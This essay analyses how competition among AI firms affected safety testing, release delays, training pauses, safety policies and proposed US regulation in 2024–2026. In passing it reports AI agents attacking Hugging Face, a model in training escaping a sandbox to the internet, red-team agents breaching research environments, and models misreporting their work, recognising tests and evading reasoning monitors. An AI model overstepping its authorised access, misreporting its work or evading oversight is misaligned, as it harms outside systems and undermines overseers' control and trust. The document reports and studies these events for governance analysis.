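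But a hidden model can also speed up research on its successor, which makes cheating more attractive. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a firm that pauses for a month while a rival's AI does all of the rival's AI research. In that month, the rival could make progress that would take several months at today's speed, and the gap would keep growing. Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed of both firms, so a leader that pauses can always expect its rival to catch up at the same rate. In Gan's baseline, research does speed up as models improve. The firms need about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months for the second half, so a three-month lead is a small part of the scale at the start and half of it near the end.

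### Does shared danger stop the race?

In the models, firms slow down by themselves only under certain conditions, even when the danger is obvious to everyone. People in the industry sometimes hope that obvious danger will be enough to make firms slow down.

| Model | Does great shared danger stop the race? | What can prevent it from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, level teams take no precautions even though disaster is then certain | – |
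| Fudenberg and Koh, rising threshold | Yes, above the upper cutoff | A leader already far above the threshold, or hidden progress |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Yes, if firms quickly see each other stop | Slow detection or low trust |
| Gan | It makes delay more valuable, but firms race on at a risk of 75% in the baseline | A strong contest for the prize |

All three models from 2026 assume that the firms know how large the danger is and agree about it. But the head of one firm may put the risk at 25% and the head of another at 1%. Carlsmith points out that the less worried firm would then race regardless of what the other did. Askell and colleagues add that careful firms expect this, which makes them less willing to hold back.

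Nobody can safely test how firms behave at different true levels of danger, but some of the other predictions could be checked. In Gan's model, firms respond to better safety by racing faster. If all of them had to raise safety from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute for customers, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Firms in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so a real shift would probably be smaller. With regular figures on how firms divide their compute, researchers could check whether capability research grows after a rise in safety work, and which other uses of compute shrink.

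Researchers could test the predictions about secrecy as outside evaluators gain access to models before release. Fudenberg and Koh expect such evaluators to make pacing easier by shortening the lag, but this works only if rivals soon learn what the evaluators have seen. If an evaluator reports only to the firm it is checking, rivals learn no sooner, and on this theory the firms' speed shouldn't change.

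Researchers could test the effect of leads by comparing how long firms spend on safety tests with how close their nearest competitor was at the time. The 2013 model predicts shorter tests when a rival is close behind. A correlation alone wouldn't show that larger leads cause longer tests, since a firm might also test an AI model for longer because it is unusually capable, and such a model is likely to have a larger lead.

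## What have firms done when safety and speed conflicted?

Frontier firms have shortened safety tests to meet launch dates, but they have also held back finished models and stopped training. Comparing these cases requires knowing what was delayed and for how long, what prompted the decision, what the firm kept selling in the meantime, what it lost by waiting, and who outside the firm can confirm these details. Few cases are documented this fully.

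Firms announce when they delay a release for safety, but not when they cut a test short. The public learns about shortened tests from employees who talk to journalists, usually anonymously. Counting the known cases would therefore show little about how often firms do either.

### Shorter tests and a "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to complete new tests for catastrophic risks in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly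 by automating them.

That reply may well be true, since an automated test can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But testers also need time to learn how to draw out a new model's abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The two newspapers' reports are evidence of rushed testing, but neither described a harm that longer tests would clearly have prevented.

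In December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times, draws on ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said researchers who weren't working on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether an idea worked. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after the leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff.

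Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because Chen could count a project to build better language models as foundational research while a colleague who wants to try a different approach sees it as product work.

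The code red is weak evidence about safety, because most of the work that reportedly lost out was other capability research, including the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E. The clearest connection to safety is the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy. Two people familiar with her exit said she had been trying to protect the mental health of users who grew attached to ChatGPT, a mission they called "impossible". A former employee told the newspaper that OpenAI had less freedom to slow down because its competitors had stronger models. Competition from Google and Anthropic clearly changed what OpenAI worked on, but the article does not establish that the safety teams lost anything as a result.

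### Finished models that waited

Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 because members of its safety team warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae, relaying a Bloomberg account, reports that competitors were hurrying to release their own models and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but the case is unusual because the warning came from staff and interrupted an imminent launch.

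That summer OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights anyone could download. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, Altman wanted more time to review high-risk areas. OpenAI could never recall the weights once people had copied them, so a problem found after release would have been much more serious than one in a model on its own servers, which it could correct or withdraw. The delay probably cost little revenue, since OpenAI was going to give the weights away. It released them that August.

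Anthropic gave up more by holding back its Mythos models from February to June 2026, which Amodei thinks used up a significant part of the company's lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he named this as one of nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost.

The delay gave partners who work on cyberdefence a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally good tool. But an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches. The head start was also short. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was eight months after Anthropic first had its own models and four months after it released them.

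Mythos became unavailable again in June because of a US government order, not Anthropic's own caution. *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026), a personal blog post from Nairobi, describes the 12 June order, which barred foreign nationals from using either model and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Both models went offline. Anthropic has since released newer versions of each.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported in late September, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company instead released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer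 for a better Astra, depending on the planned October date.

It is less clear that the successor fixed the faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1, but the card's main findings compare it only with GPT-6.

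GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks equal alignment scores from such a model mean OpenAI is losing ground. His view is reasonable because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

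OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and its safety policy required it to slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place. It called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Yet two weeks later OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the incident and served to harden its training systems. The attack probably explains most of the two-week pause, while the findings about Astra better explain why much of the work on that model stayed on hold afterwards.

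OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and Astra itself went on sale in early September, less than four weeks after the 7 August announcement. At that point OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

OpenAI did not say how much its new security standards cost. Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate doesn't measure the effect of the pause, which was mainly lost time, because a firm that stops a training run can use the same chips for something else.

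Outsiders can confirm parts of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The security company CrowdStrike helped review the attack, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. These reviews did not cover the dates or extent of the pause.

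The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

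Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the attack in July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might get out, but kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these. The August work had therefore left many routes open, and the September pause was useful because OpenAI actively searched for them. OpenAI then resumed training with no internet access.

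The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on 21 July and resumed training on 1 October, 72 days later, so some of its most advanced training was stopped for about a third of that time. The interruption was substantial, even though the first pause covered only part of the work.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back partly because they can see what their rivals are doing, but a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could have thought for three weeks that the pause was still in force. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings are good independent evidence that the problem was real, but they don't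 show how long the pause lasted.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first stoppage of 2026 was an April freeze on most new product features and on its training environments. The freeze became public only at the end of August. The better-known delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, postponed pretraining from November to January. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not change the availability of current models.

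Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and outsiders may not learn when pretraining starts. The developer who writes Tech Trenches raises this objection but still believes the company changed its schedule, because its October prospectus disclosed the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That inference is sensible, but it leaves open whether safety was the only reason. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all released advanced models later than planned in earlier years, so a company could present part of an ordinary delay as caution.

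A six-week delay may also hold back more progress than it used to. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, KTVU reports. At twice the speed, six weeks of work brings as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025, and the full range is about 8 to 18 weeks. But Anthropic gives up only part of that progress, because it can keep improving its existing models while pretraining is postponed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

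Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This affects sales more directly than the pretraining delay, because the company has already paid to develop these models. Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially, but it doesn't give an amount, name the delayed models or say when the hold began. The releases of 9 November could be compatible with the hold, for instance if it started later or covers only stronger models.

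Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, but safety and security work can go ahead once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Researchers keep their older models during the wait, so they lose only the new one's extra help. If the new model hypothetically let them work 20% faster, they would lose less than three days' work. If it doubled their speed, they would lose two weeks' work. The rule therefore slows research only a little while new models are modest improvements, and more as AI takes over the research.

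Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only between a sixth and a quarter of that. The company also decides for itself which work counts as capability research. Tech Trenches notes that the essay includes no plan for logging which jobs used the new model or for publishing the log.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios wrote that OpenAI had been the first to "blink", a reversal of the firms' usual roles. Less than a month later, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

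Each company released a model during a pause by the other. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic's pretraining was on hold, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said the model beat the most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. These dates don't show that either firm exploited the other's caution. Launches take weeks or months to prepare, so Anthropic is unlikely to have decided to release Opus 5.5 in the two days after OpenAI's pause began.

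Meta kept releasing models too. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with downloadable weights, on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times. That month the payments news site PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, however, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. xAI's parent company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, 9to5Mac reported.

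Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and at first restricted access to it, according to Business Today. By 18 November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. The website Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

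Google and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so incidents alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic announced training delays while Google kept releasing models at this pace. OpenAI's incidents were more serious, which may be part of the reason. Google was also behind in areas such as coding, and a company that is behind has more to gain from a competitor's pause.

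### Before or after the damage?

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Not published" means that the firm has given no figure for the cost.

| Case | What waited, and for how long | What prompted it | What continued | Cost | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety tests, 2024–2025 | Nothing; tests reportedly took days or a week | Launch dates | Releases | Less time to find dangers | Anonymous staff and testers; OpenAI denied cutting corners |
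| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Research outside language models, for an unknown time | Google's Gemini 3 | Work on ChatGPT | Some senior staff left | Ten current and former employees; Chen disagreed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release, almost a week | Staff warning about biological weapons | Existing models | Not published | Press account of internal events |
| Anthropic's stoppage, April 2026 | Most new features and changes to training environments; the freeze on environments lasted about a month | Exposure growing faster than defences | Existing products | Not published | None at the time |
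| Mythos, February–June 2026 | General release, four months | Hacking ability | Other models; access for partners | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | The release date is public |
| OpenAI's first pause, July–August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face; tests of Astra | Products and smaller runs | "Great cost", no figure | Government official confirmed notice of a delayed release |
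| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of top models, 11 days | Model reached the internet | Existing products | Not published | METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, cancelled; successor came on 17 November | Doubts about staying within its authority | GPT-6 Astra | Not published | The cancellation is public |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November 2026 | Start of training, at least six weeks | Higher standards | Existing models and updates | Not published | Disclosure in the prospectus |

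Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its agents had reached outside systems. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos before anyone had misused them, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had it. Those three decisions each followed a test or a warning about something the firm was already looking for, such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking or a tendency to exceed instructions. The firms had paid less attention to whether their own research environments could contain the models, and they acted on that risk only after containment had failed.

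Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to classify because the company acted before a disaster but after several warnings. Amodei said that no incident set the date, but Anthropic announced the delay four months after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations. He had also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the industry to slow down.

### Who paid for the delays?

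The training pauses mostly put future sales at risk. Postponing a finished product reduces current revenue, as with Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and the models Anthropic is now holding back. No firm in these cases chose to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

There can be a good reason to stop research runs rather than withdraw products. OpenAI said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running without the usual safeguards, and that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, stopping research runs reduced the danger far more than withdrawing products would have. It was also much cheaper. The cases can't show what a firm would do if the dangerous model brought in most of its revenue.

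Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing despite short-term harm to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. The Mythos delay is the best support for Amodei's claim, because the company gave up general sales of a finished model for four months in a market where leads don't last long. The short delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker support.

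### How critics read the timing

The most suspicious reading is that warnings about dangerous AI are a form of advertising. Sceptics told Bloomberg in 2025 that talk of danger might serve to make the technology seem more powerful. Tech Trenches finds that Anthropic's warnings from 2026 came close to its launches and fundraising. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown 10 days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and announced the training delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The author admits that he cannot prove anyone planned this timing.

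Chance could produce the same pattern. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of those 91 days, 70 fall within 11 days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a three in four chance of looking suspiciously timed. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic described the delay as a risk in its prospectus and as responsible leadership after the listing, though both descriptions can be accurate.

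OpenAI's pauses drew more sympathy. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said in August. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned. Within six weeks OpenAI had stopped training a second time and shelved a model, which suggests that the first pause was more than a gesture, though it also launched Astra in that period.

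Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that a firm should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. By that test, OpenAI was right to hold its largest run until the new requirements were in place, and Anthropic was right to be willing to extend its pretraining delay. The 14-day wait is a weaker safeguard because it ends on schedule, whatever researchers have learned about the model by then.

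## Can a firm bind itself, or must its rivals be bound too?

The firms that slowed down in 2026 could have changed their minds at any time. Frontier safety policies should make that harder, because a firm writes them before the dangerous model exists. Once it exists, the model may be worth billions of dollars a year, and executives deciding from scratch would find plenty of reasons to go ahead. To go ahead despite a published rule, they would have to break a promise in front of their staff, customers and regulators. OpenAI cited its own policy when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026, so such rules can matter, although a firm can also rewrite its own rules.

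### Two ways out of a promise

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, grouped models into AI Safety Levels and set safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The pledge covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

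Version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge in February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic reasoned that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it publishes a roadmap of goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Unlike failing to meet a condition, missing a goal does not require a firm to stop, only to explain itself. By April Anthropic had launched some ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on data retention, meeting two goals that would not have held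 up a model if missed.

Version 3.2, still current in July, added some outside control. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

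OpenAI's clause makes most sense for misuse. Once criminals can get help from an unprotected model, a second firm's refusals protect fewer people. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, since a second system that nobody can control adds to the danger from the first. Its requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the least careful rival is also weak. If the rival's filter stopped 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own from 99% to 51% and still meet that requirement. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

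Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no firm's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy if others did not adopt similar ones, so whether it broke a promise depends on how much readers were entitled to rely on the pledge. The critics have a better argument when they question the pledge's usefulness, because competition was the most predictable reason for a firm to want to skip a pause, and Anthropic dropped the pledge under competitive pressure.

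State law now gives these policies some force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. Anthropic's sales averaged about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main policy, so the document the state can enforce may not be the one that guides the company.

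### Proposals to slow down together

If a promise makes sense only when rivals match it, the obvious next step is a joint promise. In July 2026, employees of AI firms called for pacing in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for coordinated limits when safety cannot keep up.

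Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which he restated in November. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a firm with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly govern the pace of AI. Finally, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. A company can take the first step by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do. The second step is the hardest and needs both rivals and governments to take part. The United States and China have made a small start on the third with a hotline for reporting incidents.

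Altman said in mid-September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that this did not mean stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). A firm can slow down alone without an agreement, but this leaves it exposed to whatever its rivals do.

### A common limit on capability

On 22 November Pachocki made the most specific proposal so far for a joint limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it did not see in training and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

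log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score means better predictions, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. The table uses OpenAI's figures from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* and Microsoft's from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

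| | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction can thus come with large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next. He thinks AI could help produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

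He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

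Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have done little to slow OpenAI, even as its models became far more capable. That is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

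Another problem is that firms divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the logarithms add up to −200 for each. A model that divides the file into 250 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.00. Only the first would have crossed a limit of 0.90. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference, but firms would still need shared test data. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text the same way.

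A limit would also give firms a reason to understate their models' abilities, which they are normally tempted to exaggerate. A firm could test its model on unfamiliar kinds of data, or report the score of a copy saved before the end of training. An outsider would therefore have to run the test on the finished model.

Altman backed the proposal. Microsoft published its score, but that is a much smaller commitment than promising not to improve it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to a common limit.

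### Can rivals agree lawfully?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models until January, a court could treat this as such a restraint, since customers would have to wait for a better product. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition was harmful.

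A firm can still lawfully slow down alone, say so publicly, and lobby for a law that would slow everyone. Firms can also work together on test methods or incident reports with much less legal risk than if they jointly decided when to train. The agreements that would matter most, those that limit what a rival may build or when, are the legally risky ones.

Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by setting the limits itself. An accord with the president would give the firms only partial protection. The current administration could promise not to sue, but a president cannot change a statute, and states and private companies could still bring antitrust cases.

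Securities law may also discourage openness. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may find it hard to publish its own perplexity scores before its post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December, because investors could sue over numbers missing from the prospectus. But Amodei announced the pretraining delay during the quiet period, so it is at most a partial excuse. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so shareholders, at least, should not read Amodei's essays as promises about what the company will do.

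### Can they check each other?

Each firm would have to know that its rivals were complying with the agreement. Checking a limit on pretraining means finding every large training run, including any in rented data centres, and testing the resulting models. Checking a limit on the use of AI in research is harder, because the same model might help a researcher fix a safety monitor and then speed up a training method. Inspectors would need records of what each agent did and a rule for deciding which tasks the limit covers.

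Embedded evaluators are the best candidates for this work, since they could read those records and talk to staff. They would also see trade secrets, so to protect these, they could report only whether a firm has kept to the limit. A rival can learn that a model scored 0.72 against a limit of 0.70 without learning how the model works. But each evaluator with deep access is another person whose account an attacker could steal, so more thorough inspection makes the models harder to protect.

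### Amodei's five principles for a law

A law would bind rivals that refuse to agree and avoid the antitrust problem. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. On 30 November Amodei published an outline with five principles.

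1. A firm would have to assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and not only before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share more sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also test how well the firm protects its weights and secrets. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if it found the risk unacceptable.
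3. Firms would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A firm would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.
5. Firms would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives the details of the first two, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) includes the last in its summary.

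The White House Accord of September is much weaker. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A firm that signed the accord and failed an audit could still train its next model, whereas the government could stop it under Amodei's second principle. Amodei signed the accord, but wrote two months later that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

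Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first three would have much force. He values the risk reports that firms already publish, because they often contain alarming or embarrassing findings. But he cannot see how to write a reporting requirement that would stop a reluctant firm from submitting an empty document. The same problem applies to audits unless the law states what counts as failing one.

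Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. He also wants firms to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. This would still give firms a reason to be careful about dangers that legislators did not foresee.

### How a waiting period would work

The waiting period is the most original part of the outline. According to *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control, and regulators could extend it. People would have time to run more safety tests and would stay involved in each step of development.

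The effect grows as research speeds up. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model builds its successor and the wait is added to the building time. The table shows how many generations a firm could then complete in a year.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 days | 18 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
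| 5 days | 73 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

However fast research became, a firm could complete at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

Real firms would lose less, since they would keep their older models. The rule also limits the number of steps but not their size, so a firm might make each generation a bigger step, which would give testers more to examine in the same 60 days. The fifth principle matters here because a safety threshold applies to large steps as well as small ones.

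Some critics think even the full package is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the question of how long to wait, but regulators would need an enforceable definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built such a system.

### Where the bills stand

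The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the House of Representatives, is the bill closest to a general framework. Restrepo (2026) wrote in July, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, that it could become the first comprehensive national system for overseeing frontier AI. Congress had not enacted it by early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the Act's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

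Other bills face the same deadline. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Members of both parties support mandatory rules for managing the risks of frontier models, and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill of this kind in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

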